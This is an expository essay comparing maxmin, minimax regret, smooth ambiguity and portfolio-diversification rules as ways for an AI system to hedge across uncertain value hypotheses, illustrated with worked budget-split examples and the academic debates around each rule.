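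The change concerns independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. The usual choices about the urn violate it. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a bettor keeps the original bet or swaps it for a bet on yellow. A bet on black then has a half chance of winning if the ball is black or yellow, and a bet on red has a half chance of winning if the ball is red or yellow. The bettor who preferred black to red now prefers the mixture with red. Adding yellow protects a bet on red, because fewer red balls means more yellow ones, but it adds ambiguity to a bet on black.

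Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with two weaker axioms:

- Certainty-independence keeps the original requirement only when the third option is worth the same in every state. Such an option can't protect against anything, so mixing it in gives no reason to change a ranking.
- Uncertainty aversion requires that if the agent is indifferent between two options, it ranks a mixture of them at least as high as either. Red and yellow each have a lowest chance of 1/4, but a bettor who tosses a coin to choose between them wins with probability 1/3, however many of the 80 balls are red.

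The theorem is that an agent satisfies all these axioms exactly when some utility function u and some set C of probability distributions represent its preferences, so that it ranks options by

the minimum, over every P in C, of the expected utility of the option under P.

The agent's preferences determine C uniquely. If they also satisfy full independence, C contains a single distribution and the rule becomes ordinary expected utility. The theorem doesn't specify which set a sensible agent would have. In their survey *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) call the rule's account of how people decide "rather intuitive, if extreme".

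### Carrying the rule over to values

To apply maxmin to values, replace the states of the world with value hypotheses. C becomes a set of admissible credences in the hypotheses, and the agent maximizes

M(a) = the minimum, over every p in C, of p₁E[u₁(a)] + p₂E[u₂(a)] + …

If C contains every possible assignment of credences, including certainty in any one hypothesis, then the minimum is the score under the worst hypothesis, and credences don't matter. *Maxmin under risk* (Maccheroni 2002) gives conditions under which an agent acts similarly, judging each option by the lowest expected utility it receives from any function in a set of utility functions. The set is interpreted as reflecting the agent's uncertainty about how to evaluate the outcomes. *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space* (Cerreia-Vioglio 2009) also connects this kind of pessimism to a lack of confidence about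 one's future tastes. The milder version, with limited credences, has the same mathematical form as this extreme one, because each admissible p produces one averaged function ū, and the agent takes the worst case over those averages.

Applying maxmin to value hypotheses requires a stronger assumption about scales than maximizing expected value does. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's setting, the agent has one utility function, so 10 points mean the same in every state. Each value hypothesis has its own utility function, and expected value maximization needs those functions to share only a unit. Maxmin also needs them to share a zero, because it depends on which hypothesis gives an option the lowest score.

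Where the scales do match, maxmin can select the option that is best on one hypothesis even when the others outweigh it. In the earlier case, the true hypothesis has credence 0.4. One option scores 0 on it and 1 on the rest, and the other scores 1 on it and 0.3 on the rest. If the credence could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, the lowest expected value is 0.50 for the first option and 0.51 for the second. Maxmin therefore selects the second, which scores higher on the true hypothesis.

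### When maxmin hedges

In the 100-unit example, a split that gives x units to project A is worth px + (1 − p)(100 − x), where p is the credence in hypothesis 1. Suppose p may lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75. If A gets more than half the budget, the least favourable credence is 0.45 and the split is worth 55 − 0.1x, so each further unit for A lowers its value. If A gets less than half, the least favourable credence is 0.75 and the split is worth 25 + 0.5x, so each further unit for A raises its value. The best choice is therefore the even split, which is worth 50 whatever the credence.

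Now suppose p can lie only between 0.55 and 0.65. When A gets more than half the units, the least favourable credence is 0.55 and the expected value is 45 + 0.1x. This value rises until A has all 100 units, where it reaches 55. So maxmin gives the same corner solution as expected value maximization.

Both ranges centre on 0.6. Maxmin hedges only with the first, because only that range includes credences both above and below one half, and so leaves open which project is better. With linear returns, nothing else about the range affects the size of the hedge. An agent whose credence could be anything from 0.49 to 0.99 also splits the budget evenly, although A is the better project at nearly every credence in that range.

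Maxmin's choice depends on where each hypothesis sets its zero. If we add 100 points to every score under hypothesis 1, an expected value maximizer makes the same choice as before. But with credences from 0.45 to 0.75, the lowest expected value of a split becomes 100 − 0.1x, so maxmin now gives the whole budget to B.

Some decision theorists prefer a more modest rule, due to Truman Bewley, which ranks one option above another only if it has higher expected value under every admissible credence. With credences from 0.45 to 0.75, this rule can't rank any split above any other. It can also allow someone to pass up a sure gain. A summary of Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* describes someone whose credence in a claim ranges from 10 to 80 percent. One bet pays $15 if the claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both earns $5 for certain, but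 a permissive version of the rule lets the person decline each one in turn. Maxmin, applied to the two bets as a package, takes both. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a way to combine the rules, in which an agent keeps the rankings that hold under every credence in the set and uses maxmin, with the same set, to rank the remaining options.

### Who chooses the set

Since maxmin hedges only when the set is wide enough, whoever chooses the set largely decides how cautious the agent will be. Gilboa and Marinacci mention a simple way to choose it, which is to start from a best guess and include every probability within some distance of it. The two ranges above have this form, with margins of 0.15 and 0.05 around 0.6. Maxmin hedges if the margin is more than 0.1 and doesn't if it is less.

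That threshold is more troubling than the jump that expected value maximization makes at a credence of one half, where a small error loses little value. A maxmin agent with a best guess of 0.6 and a margin near 0.1 chooses between an even split worth 50 on that guess and a corner worth 60. A tiny change in the margin therefore raises or lowers the expected value by 10 points.

The set could instead cover the range of expert opinion. But maxmin depends only on the extremes of that range, so one eccentric expert can change the decision, however many others disagree. Excluding eccentric views requires a standard for what counts as eccentric. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's proposal to apply worst-case reasoning only to threats that pass some minimal test of plausibility. Sunstein points out that anyone who can dismiss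 an outcome as unrealistic has already assigned it some sort of probability.

Admitting every credence avoids this choice, but it can make maxmin refuse extremely favourable bets. The argument for admitting them all is that a value hypothesis is either right or wrong, so an agent that knew enough would have a credence of 0 or 1. *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that defends expected utility, gives this example of the problem. Suppose a tennis match is over, and a trusted friend gives you a complicated logical sentence that is true only if Anabel won. You haven't worked out whether it is true, but you know that your credence ought to be 0 or 1. If you put both in your set and use maxmin, you will refuse a bet at a billion to one on either player, because under one of the two credences you are certain to lose.

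### Pessimistic hypotheses and paralysis

Under the extreme version of maxmin, a single hypothesis can determine every decision. Suppose two hypotheses give scores between 0 and 100, and a third, on which almost everything that happens is bad, gives scores between −1,000 and −990. The third hypothesis always gives the lowest score, so the agent chooses whichever option scores best on it, even if the choice changes that score by only 10 points and the other two scores by 100.

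In the earlier example, a unit was worth 1 point on A under one hypothesis and 1,000 points on B under the other. An agent that maximizes the lower of the two scores gives A about 99.9 units, because only a tenth of a unit on B earns the same score under the second hypothesis. It would do this even if it were almost certain that the second hypothesis was right. Expected value maximization has the opposite weakness, fanaticism, in which a very unlikely hypothesis can determine the choice if its stakes are high enough.

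Limiting the credences reduces this problem. If the pessimistic hypothesis can have a credence of at most 1 percent, its 10-point range changes the value of an option by at most 0.1 points, so the choice depends almost entirely on the other hypotheses. This protection still depends on how the pessimistic scores are scaled. If they are multiplied by 1,000, they can change an option's value by up to 100 points at 1 percent credence, as much as the full range of the other hypotheses.

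Maxmin can also paralyse an agent. Suppose an action scores 100 under hypothesis 1 and −1 under hypothesis 2, while doing nothing scores 0 under both. The extreme version does nothing. An agent with a set of credences acts unless the set includes a credence in hypothesis 2 above about 99 percent. If the action scores −1,000 under hypothesis 2, the agent does nothing whenever the set includes a credence in that hypothesis above about 9 percent. An AI system with many hypotheses and many possible actions could easily find that each action scores this badly under at least one hypothesis.

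Inaction wins here only because every hypothesis gives it a score of zero, and a hypothesis that counts failing to help as a serious harm would score it lower. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum post about investing and donating, similarly argues that if doing nothing is as ambiguous as the other options, it should get only an equal share. This answers the objection that maxmin always favours inaction, but a maxmin agent could still reject a very good action to avoid a slightly worse worst case.

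Sunstein examines when that would be reasonable, starting from three conditions set out by the philosopher John Rawls: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with outcomes that are hard to accept. The second condition fails in most policy disputes. Sunstein's examples include artificial intelligence, where eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate large gains in money, health and safety.

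An option with a best case of 10 and a worst case of −5 beats one with a best case of 15 and a worst case of −6 if only the worst case counts. Sunstein would first ask whether the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death or barely noticeable, and how much better 15 is than 10. If value hypotheses already have scores on a common scale, the size of both differences is known, and maxmin ignores the difference between the best cases. The smooth ambiguity rule is less extreme, since it gives low scores more weight without ignoring the others.

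### Minimax regret

Another rule, minimax regret, is meant to limit missed opportunities instead of low scores. An option's regret is how much less valuable it is than the best available option, given what is actually true. The rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a fatal disease called x-pox that has infected a whole community. One of two treatments works, but there is no information about which, and taking both is deadly. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either everyone or no one, while giving each treatment to half the community saves exactly half. Maxmin and minimax regret both recommend the even split. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either the split or uniform treatment.

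The rules differ when the agent has some information. In the 100-unit example with credences from 0.45 to 0.75, the regret at each credence is the expected value of the best split minus that of the chosen split. Suppose A gets x units. At a credence of 0.75, each unit that A doesn't get adds 0.5 points to the regret. At 0.45, each unit that A does get adds 0.1 points. The largest regret is smallest when 0.5(100 − x) = 0.1x, so A gets 83⅓ units.

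| Units for A | Lowest expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 10 |
| 83⅓ | 46.7 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 0 | 25 | 50 |

The minimax regret split scores 3.3 points lower than the even split at the least favourable credence and 16.7 points higher at the most favourable. The rule also responds gradually to the evidence. If the lowest admissible credence rises from 0.45 to 0.49, A's share rises from 83 units to 96, and it reaches 100 when the lowest credence reaches one half. Under maxmin, A's share stays at 50 and then jumps to 100. With credences from 0.55 to 0.65, both rules give everything to A. Regret depends only on differences within a hypothesis, so minimax regret needs a shared unit but not a shared zero.

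In another of Manski's examples, the difference matters over time. Students in a school district complete 2.7 grades of high school on average, and a new preparatory program could produce any average from 0 to 4. Maxmin keeps every student in the old curriculum, because any use of the new program could lower the average. If the district learns about the program only by using it, it will make the same choice every year. Minimax regret puts 32.5 percent of the first group in the program. In Manski's scenario, that share rises to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 percent as results come in, and the program turns out to produce an average of 3.1.

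Under minimax regret, an option that the agent rejects can change its choice between two others, a defect that maxmin avoids. Suppose option P scores 8 and 2 under two hypotheses, and option Q scores 4 and 5. If any credence is admissible, P's largest regret is 3 and Q's is 4, so the agent chooses P. Adding an option R that scores 0 and 10 raises P's largest regret to 8 and Q's to 5, so the agent switches to Q. Maxmin chooses Q in both cases. If an AI system generates its own list of plans and uses minimax regret, its choice could depend on which rejected plans it happened to generate.

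### Are precise credences arbitrary?

The main argument for using a set of credences is that a single credence would often be arbitrary. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a couple, John and Lisa, who look up their risk of heart disease on five medical websites. The estimates range from 25 to 53 percent for John and from 11 to 27 percent for Lisa, even though researchers have data on many similar patients. The standard axioms imply that John should act on some probability, but they don't determine which. Gilboa and Marinacci ask why it would be rational for him to base important decisions on a number he picked arbitrarily, when he could admit that he doesn't know.

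They also warn that the urn makes the problem look too easy. Someone who knows nothing about the colours can treat red and yellow as equally likely, because the information about them is symmetric. Most real questions lack that symmetry. Value hypotheses do too, and equal credences would depend on how finely the agent divides up the theories. There are also no past cases from which to estimate how often utilitarianism turns out to be true. MacAskill and Ord themselves don't assume that people have precise credences in moral theories, and they think a modified version of their view would work with imprecise ones.

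Someone can accept imprecise credences without accepting maxmin. In *Impartial Evaluation Under Ambiguity*, Bradley agrees that demanding precise probabilities can be unreasonable when the evidence is thin. But he shows that an impartial judge of people's wellbeing who meets some weak conditions can't be sensitive to ambiguity at all. The conditions are that the judge treats people as interchangeable, responds positively to what is good for each of them, and ranks a prospect at least as high as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. His result concerns uncertainty about how well people will fare, so extending it to uncertainty about values would take a further argument.

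Bayesians answer that an imprecise credence is just more uncertainty, which the agent can average over. If every credence from 0.45 to 0.75 seems equally plausible, the average is 0.6, and the agent should give A the whole budget. *Knightian uncertainty* recommends wider error bars and more willingness to gather information, both of which are compatible with maximizing expected utility. It would put any further caution into the utilities. A defender of maxmin can reply that treating all those credences as equally plausible is another arbitrary choice, but the endpoints 0.45 and 0.75 are open to the same objection.

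The essay's other objection is harder to answer. Maxmin guards only against the uncertainty that someone has chosen to represent with a set, and it handles the rest by expected value. In the essay's example, a player faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and chooses between two drawers. One drawer pays $2 or $10, depending on the box. In the worse box, the other drawer loses $1,000 with 99 percent probability, but a rare large prize gives it the higher expected value. A maxmin player assumes the worse box and takes the gamble. An AI system that used maxmin over value hypotheses would likewise accept a plan with a 99 percent chance of disaster if a small chance of something wonderful gave the plan a high enough expected score under every hypothesis.

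## Smooth ambiguity: graded caution across hypotheses

Maxmin looks only at an option's lowest expected value, and its caution depends on a set that someone has to choose. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002, published in a journal in 2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that takes account of every probability distribution the agent considers possible and allows any degree of caution. The agent has credences about which distribution is right. It works out an option's expected utility under each one, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages the transformed results:

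V(f) = μ₁φ(E₁[u(f)]) + μ₂φ(E₂[u(f)]) + …

Here μ₁ is the agent's credence that distribution 1 is right, and E₁ is the expectation under that distribution.

If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, it rises more and more slowly, so a drop in expected utility lowers φ by more than an equal rise would increase it. The agent therefore dislikes options whose expected utility varies from one distribution to another. Suppose a bettor thinks the urn of 120 balls, 40 of them black, holds either 30 or 50 red ones, with equal probability. A bet on red wins with probability 1/4 or 5/12, which averages 1/3, the same as a bet on black. If φ is the square root, black scores 0.577 and red scores 0.573, so the bettor picks black. The bettor also narrowly prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", so the rule fits both of the usual choices.

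The reason for a concave φ is that a guess deserves less trust than a known chance. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine a manager who consults several experts. The manager might give a 20 percent chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but would rely on that guess more cautiously than on a 20 percent chance in a fair lottery.

They say a main advantage over maxmin is that the smooth rule separates ambiguity from the agent's attitude to it. The credences μ represent how much ambiguity the agent faces, and φ represents how much the agent minds it. In maxmin, a wider set of distributions could mean that the agent knows less or that it is more averse to ambiguity. An economist might want to know how a contract would change if the worker became more averse to ambiguity but knew just as much as before. Widening the worker's set can't easily answer that question, but with the smooth rule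 the economist can change φ and leave μ alone. As aversion grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin over the same distributions.

### Splitting the 100 units

To apply the rule to values, put each value hypothesis in the place of a distribution:

S(a) = p₁φ(E[u₁(a)]) + p₂φ(E[u₂(a)]) + …

A designer can now make an AI more cautious without changing its credences. A convenient family of functions is φ(t) = t^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with φ(t) = log t when γ = 1. Setting γ = 0 gives expected value maximization, and higher values of γ make the AI more cautious.

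In the 100-unit example, project A has x units and scores x under hypothesis 1, while B has the rest and scores 100 − x under hypothesis 2. At the best split, moving a little more of the budget to A adds as much to one term of the sum as it takes from the other. This gives 0.6/x^γ = 0.4/(100 − x)^γ, or

x/(100 − x) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/γ)

| γ | Units for A | Units for B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
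| near 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 98.3 | 1.7 | 59.7 |
| 0.5 | 69.2 | 30.8 | 53.8 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 60 | 40 | 52 |
| 2 | 55.1 | 44.9 | 51.0 |
| very large | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With the logarithm, each project gets a share equal to the credence in its hypothesis. Nash's bargaining solution gives the same shares if the credences are the bargaining weights and a failure to agree scores zero. At very large γ, the agent in effect maximizes the score under the worst hypothesis.

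The split at γ = 0.5 matches the one an expected value maximizer chose when value grew with the square root of spending. An observer who saw only the split couldn't tell whether the agent was cautious about values or believed that spending has diminishing returns.

The smooth rule shifts the budget gradually as credences change, with no threshold at which a tiny change moves all of it. If the credence in hypothesis 1 falls from 0.51 to 0.49, A's allocation falls from 51 units to 49 at γ = 1, and from about 60 to 40 at γ = 0.1. The rule can also protect a hypothesis that the others outweigh. In the earlier case of a true hypothesis with credence 0.4, any γ above about 0.09 makes the agent choose the option worth 0.58 over the one worth 0.6, which scores zero under the true hypothesis.

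### Expected scores or final scores

When the facts are uncertain too, the agent has to apply φ either before or after averaging over them. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, distinguish ex-ante evaluation, which scores an option while its outcome is still open, from ex-post evaluation, which scores each way it could turn out. They analyse expected value rules, but point out that cautious rules such as maximin face the same choice. For the smooth rule, the two versions are:

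- Ex-ante: p₁φ(E[u₁(a)]) + p₂φ(E[u₂(a)]) + …
- Ex-post: p₁E[φ(u₁(a))] + p₂E[φ(u₂(a))] + …

The ex-ante and ex-post formulas agree when the facts are certain, as in the table, but they imply different attitudes to risk. The difference is easiest to see in an agent that is sure of one hypothesis. Under the ex-ante formula, this agent maximizes its expected score, because the formula penalizes only differences between hypotheses, not factual risk. Under the ex-post formula, the same agent is still cautious, because φ penalizes any spread in final scores, whatever causes it.

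Suppose the agent flips a weighted coin, giving everything to A with probability 0.69 and everything to B otherwise. The expected scores are 69 under hypothesis 1 and 31 under hypothesis 2. If φ is the square root, the ex-ante formula gives the coin flip 7.2, the same as a 69/31 split. But once the coin lands, the outcome scores zero under one of the hypotheses. The ex-post formula accounts for this and gives the flip only 5.4. A designer who wants a tolerable result whichever hypothesis is right should therefore prefer the ex-post formula.

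The ex-post formula has a different problem. It can select an option that has a lower expected score under every hypothesis. Suppose that, under every hypothesis, a safe option scores 40 and a risky one has an even chance of 100 or 0. The risky option has the higher expected score, 50 to 40, but the ex-post formula with a square root gives the safe option 6.3 and the risky one 5, so it selects the safe one. The ex-ante formula never makes that choice, but it violates independence, because it rates the coin flip at 7.2, higher than giving everything to A (6) or everything to B (4). The economist John Harsanyi proved that, given a few other standard axioms, only a weighted sum of the scores avoids both problems.

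The ex-post formula treats facts and values alike, as MacAskill and Ord argue a rule should. It is equivalent to maximizing the expected value of a single function of outcomes, p₁φ(u₁) + p₂φ(u₂) + ….

A hypothesis can also include a view about risk. Dietrich and Jabarian allow a hypothesis to score a gamble above or below the average of its outcomes. For example, a hypothesis might score an even chance of 100 or 0 at 40 instead of 50. The ex-ante formula can use the 40 in place of the expected score. The ex-post formula uses only the 100 and the 0, so φ overrides whatever the hypothesis implies about risk.

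### Epstein's urns

In *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, Epstein (2010) disputes that the model separates ambiguity from the attitude to it. In one thought experiment, an urn holds three balls. One is red, and the colours of the other two depend on the label of a ball drawn from a second urn. The label b makes both blue, g makes both green, and r makes one blue and one green. The second urn also holds three balls, one labelled r and the others labelled b or g in an unknown mix.

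People who dislike ambiguity should prefer betting on r to betting on b, just as they prefer betting on red to betting on blue. If anything, the preference should be stronger for the labels, because they know that blue has at least a one in nine chance but know nothing about how many balls carry a b. Yet the model's axioms require ordinary expected utility for bets on which distribution is right. In Epstein's setup these are the bets on the labels, so the model rules out the usual ambiguity-averse choices where the ambiguity is greatest.

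A variation challenges the separation directly. The construction urn now has 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r, and the bettor learns that at least 20 are labelled b and at least 20 are labelled g. Betting on blue should now seem less uncertain. But by symmetry the three labels were equally likely before the news and still are, so μ hasn't changed. Only a change in φ could explain the bettor's new confidence, but φ was supposed to stay the same for a given person across situations.

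Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that the bettor's real uncertainty is about the contents of the construction urn, which Epstein's list of possibilities leaves out. In their example, the urn holds six balls. Two are labelled r and the other four are each labelled b or g, so there are five possible mixes, and μ should assign credences to these five. Learning that the urn contains at least one b and one g rules out the mixes with four b's or four g's, which changes μ but not φ.

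Their reply gives the intuitive results. With a square-root φ and equal credence in the five mixes, a bet on blue is as good as a known 31.2 percent chance of winning. The news raises this to 32.7 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for red. The model also allows the usual preference for r over b and makes it stronger than the preference for red over blue. If the bettor learns the exact mix, no ambiguity remains and ordinary expected utility applies.

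Epstein had anticipated this response and argued that if theorists can always expand the list of possibilities, no observed choice could refute the axiom about bets on distributions, at least when the construction urn exists only in the bettor's mind. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that experimenters can test the axiom with physical urns, and that the list isn't arbitrary because it has to cover the information the agent receives.

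Their answer resolves the paradox, but the same problem affects the version for values. Compare an agent whose credence of 0.6 in hypothesis 1 rests on strong evidence with one who finds 0.45 and 0.75 equally plausible. The formula gives both the same split because it uses only the average credence. Applying φ instead to the expected value of a split at each plausible credence could distinguish them. For the unsure agent, these values are 55 − 0.1x and 25 + 0.5x when A gets x units. The agent with the firm credence then gives everything to A, and so does the unsure agent if φ is the logarithm. The unsure agent starts to hedge only when γ exceeds about 3.15, and at γ = 5 it still gives A about 80 units. Most of the hedging in the table is therefore a response to not knowing which hypothesis is right, and very little of it would remain if the agent were cautious only about its credences.

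Epstein's other thought experiment concerns two urns, each with 50 red and blue balls in unknown, unrelated proportions. A bettor can bet on red from one urn, bet on red from the other, or let a fair coin decide. Epstein sees no reason to value the coin, since neither bet offsets the other, and it adds nothing under maxmin. Under the smooth rule, the coin does add value. If the chance of red in each urn is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, a square-root φ makes a single bet as good as a known 45 percent chance of winning and the coin as good as a 47.5 percent chance. Klibanoff and colleagues defend this as ordinary diversification, since the coin halves the bettor's exposure to each urn. They cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji that found evidence of this preference among people averse to ambiguity.

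### A foundation without bets on distributions

Part of the dispute arose because the original axioms concern bets on which probability distribution is right, and such bets are unusual. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth rule from preferences between ordinary options alone. Their main axiom concerns events for which the agent's conditional preferences don't depend on what would have happened if the event had not occurred. If the agent prefers one option to another conditional on every such event, mixing both with the same third option must not reverse the ranking. They also prove that, unless φ is a straight line, the agent's preferences determine μ uniquely and φ up to a change of scale. This supports the separation that Epstein questioned.

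Their result requires the agent to believe that some observation would reveal which distribution is right. Someone could open the urn and count the balls, or watch a long series of draws. Observation could also resolve some uncertainty about values. The household robot that doesn't know whether its owner wants clean floors or quiet could ask. But it is hard to think of an observation that would settle whether happiness or virtue is what matters. For that kind of uncertainty, the smooth rule needs other arguments to support it.

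Denti and Pomatto also criticize the interpretation of μ as a measure of confidence in one's own beliefs. It is hard to see what evidence could reveal such confidence, and an agent that has beliefs about its beliefs could just as well have beliefs about those second-order beliefs. The same objection applies to using φ at the level of credences, as in the calculation with 0.45 and 0.75.

### What could justify a particular φ?

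Economists treat φ as a matter of taste and can try to estimate it from people's choices. According to Epstein, several finance researchers used the power function in the table and chose its parameter based on how people bet on urns. He sees no justification for this, while Klibanoff and colleagues maintain that their reply answers his objection. Even if the method works for investors, a person's reluctance to bet money on an unfamiliar urn isn't evidence of how an AI should act when it is unsure what matters.

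An agent could take its attitude to risk from the value hypotheses themselves. In the 2018 version of their paper, Dietrich and Jabarian call a theory impartial if its attitude to risk comes from the hypotheses the agent considers possible. The standard expected value rule is impartial about factual risk, because it uses each hypothesis's own score for a gamble. But it is neutral about the risk of having the wrong values, whatever the hypotheses imply about risk. Dietrich and Jabarian conditionally defend a theory that is impartial about both kinds of risk, because it respects the agent's beliefs about risk and doesn't impose an ad hoc attitude.

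By this standard, choosing γ = 1 because a 60/40 split looks reasonable is ad hoc, and so is assuming γ = 0. An impartial agent has some reason to hedge if some hypotheses are risk-averse, but none if they are all neutral about risk. A defender of φ could reply that a hypothesis's view of ordinary gambles doesn't settle how to act when the hypothesis itself may be false.

A designer might instead choose φ for the allocations it produces. Giving each hypothesis a share of the budget equal to its credence is easy to explain, but the logarithm does this in the example only because each project is worthless under the other project's hypothesis. Suppose a unit spent on B is also worth half a point under hypothesis 1. An expected value maximizer then gives B everything, since a unit has an expected value of 0.7 on B and 0.6 on A. The logarithm gives A 20 units, although the credence in hypothesis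 1 is still 0.6. This adjustment is sensible, but it means that proportional shares can't justify choosing γ = 1.

### Zeros, units and Nissan-Rozen's objection

Like maxmin, the smooth rule depends on where each scale has its zero. In the original theorem, anyone who rescales the utility function has to adjust φ to match. This is harmless when there is only one utility function, but a single φ can't match separate changes to several value hypotheses. If we add 100 points to every score under hypothesis 1, A's allocation under the logarithm drops from 60 units to 20, because the score under hypothesis 1 is now high whatever the agent does.

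Power functions also cause problems at and below zero. Most are undefined for negative scores, and when γ is 1 or more, φ falls without limit as a score approaches zero. An option that scores zero under a hypothesis with a credence of one in a million then ranks below an option that scores 0.001 under every hypothesis, however high the first option's other scores are.

Klibanoff and colleagues' exponential function, φ(t) = −e^(−αt)/α, works for negative scores, but lowering all of a hypothesis's scores has the same effect as raising its credence. The pessimistic hypothesis from the last section has scores between −1,000 and −990, while the other hypotheses have scores between 0 and 100. If the pessimistic hypothesis has a credence of 1 percent and α = 0.01, its 10-point range counts for about 33 times as much as the others' 100-point range. For an expected value maximizer, it would count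 for about a thousandth as much as theirs.

A designer could set each hypothesis's zero at the score of a fixed baseline, such as doing nothing. That gives the zero a meaning, but the size of the hedge then depends on the baseline. Options worse than the baseline also get negative scores, for which most power functions are undefined.

The smooth rule can depend less on units than expected value does. In the earlier high-stakes case, the expected value maximizer gave everything to B because a hypothesis with credence 0.01 assigned 1,000 points to each unit there. Under the smooth rule, A gets about 91 units with γ = 0.5 and 99 with the logarithm. The logarithm would still give A 99 units if the 1,000 were a million, because multiplying a hypothesis's scores by a constant adds the same amount to the logarithm of every score, which doesn't change the best allocation. The logarithm therefore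 requires a meaningful zero for each hypothesis but no exchange rate between them. Like rescaling every hypothesis to the same range, it also removes real differences in stakes.

Ittay Nissan-Rozen's *Against Moral Hedging* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2015) presents a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value that also applies to a wider family of rules, including risk-averse ones. Nissan-Rozen attributes the failure to the assumption that moral value is comparable across theories. If that is right, making φ concave doesn't help, because an agent that can't meaningfully add two theories' scores also can't tell which theory's score is low enough to need protection. A logarithmic φ avoids comparing units, but it still needs a zero point for each theory, and many theories don't define one.

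## Diversification in finance and in giving

Investors don't have the problem of comparing scales, because every asset's return is measured in money. The theory of diversification rests on two facts. First, money has diminishing utility. Losing $50,000 hurts most people more than gaining $50,000 helps them, so they will accept a slightly lower average return for a steadier one. Second, assets don't all rise and fall together, so a mixture is usually steadier than its parts.

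Suppose two assets each have an expected return of 8 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 20 percent. Every mixture of them also has an expected return of 8 percent. If an investor puts half the money in each, the standard deviation is 20 × √((1 + ρ)/2) percent, where ρ is the correlation between the two returns. The standard deviation is still 20 percent if the assets always move together (ρ = 1), but it falls to 17.3 percent at ρ = 0.5 and 14.1 percent at ρ = 0.

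Harry Markowitz turned this idea into a rule for choosing portfolios in 1952. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the expected returns of two assets above the safe rate of interest, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be their standard deviations. The investor chooses the amounts x₁ and x₂ that maximize

x₁μ₁ + x₂μ₂ − (γ/2)(x₁²σ₁² + x₂²σ₂² + 2ρx₁x₂σ₁σ₂)

The first two terms add up to the expected return, the expression in the second pair of brackets is the variance, and γ measures how much the investor dislikes variance.

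The 100-unit example seems well suited to this rule because project A has value only under hypothesis 1 and project B only under hypothesis 2. Their correlation is therefore −1, and an even split removes all the variance. With credence 0.6 in hypothesis 1, a split that gives A x units has an expected score of 40 + 0.2x and a variance of 0.24(2x − 100)². The best split gives A about 50 + 0.21/γ units, which is 71 units at γ = 0.01 and reaches 100 when γ falls to about 0.004. Hedging reduces variance effectively here because the correlation is negative, but an agent that is indifferent to variance still has no reason to hedge.

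### Estimation error and equal weights

Investors also have a reason to diversify that doesn't depend on their attitude to risk. They have to estimate expected returns and correlations from past data, and Markowitz's formula can turn a small error in an estimate into a huge position. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal 2006; journal version 2009) cites Richard Michaud's 1989 description of this "error-maximizing" property, which is related to the optimizer's curse.

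In their example, two assets have the same true expected return of 8 percent and the same standard deviation of 20 percent, with a correlation of 0.99. The best split is half and half. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9 percent, the formula puts 635 percent of the money in the first asset and −535 percent in the second. The negative position means short selling, which is selling borrowed units of an asset. This portfolio's true expected return is still 8 percent, but its standard deviation is about 26 percent, compared with about 20 percent for the even split.

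DeMiguel and colleagues tested 14 models for choosing portfolios, many of them designed to cope with estimation error, against the simple rule of putting an equal share in every asset. They used seven sets of monthly returns, such as those of US industries and of national stock markets. In each month they estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio, recorded its return in the next month, and moved the window forward. They compared the results on three measures:

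- the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation
- the certainty equivalent, which is the safe return that the investor would accept in place of the portfolio
- turnover, or how much trading the strategy requires

No model was consistently better than equal weights on any of these measures. The model with the best Sharpe ratios minimized variance without using expected returns or allowing short selling, but its lead over equal weights wasn't statistically significant in any dataset. DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that, with figures typical of the US stock market, Markowitz's formula would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months, or 500 years, for 50.

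One of the models they considered applies maxmin to a set of possible expected returns. The resulting portfolio is a blend of Markowitz's and the one with the lowest variance, and it didn't beat equal weights either.

Later tests mostly support these findings. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) extended the data to 2023, adding the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. The models had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights in 19 comparisons, up from 5 in the original study, perhaps because markets had become more volatile. Still, no model consistently outperformed equal weights. Li examined 13 strategies that other researchers had presented as better than equal weights. None was significantly better in more than a tenth of 6,000 sampled sets of US stocks.

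These results support equal weights as a benchmark, and DeMiguel and colleagues say they aren't recommending the rule. The case for equal weights is weaker still for an AI system with several value hypotheses. Much of the damage in finance comes from short selling, and an agent dividing a budget can't spend a negative amount on a project. If the investor in the example couldn't sell short, the mistaken estimate would lead them to put all the money in the first asset, and the standard deviation would rise only from 19.95 to 20 percent. A small error in a credence likewise loses little expected value, as the jump between 0.51 and 0.49 showed. Investors also find out each month how their assets have performed, so researchers can measure how bad the estimates are, but there is no such record for value hypotheses.

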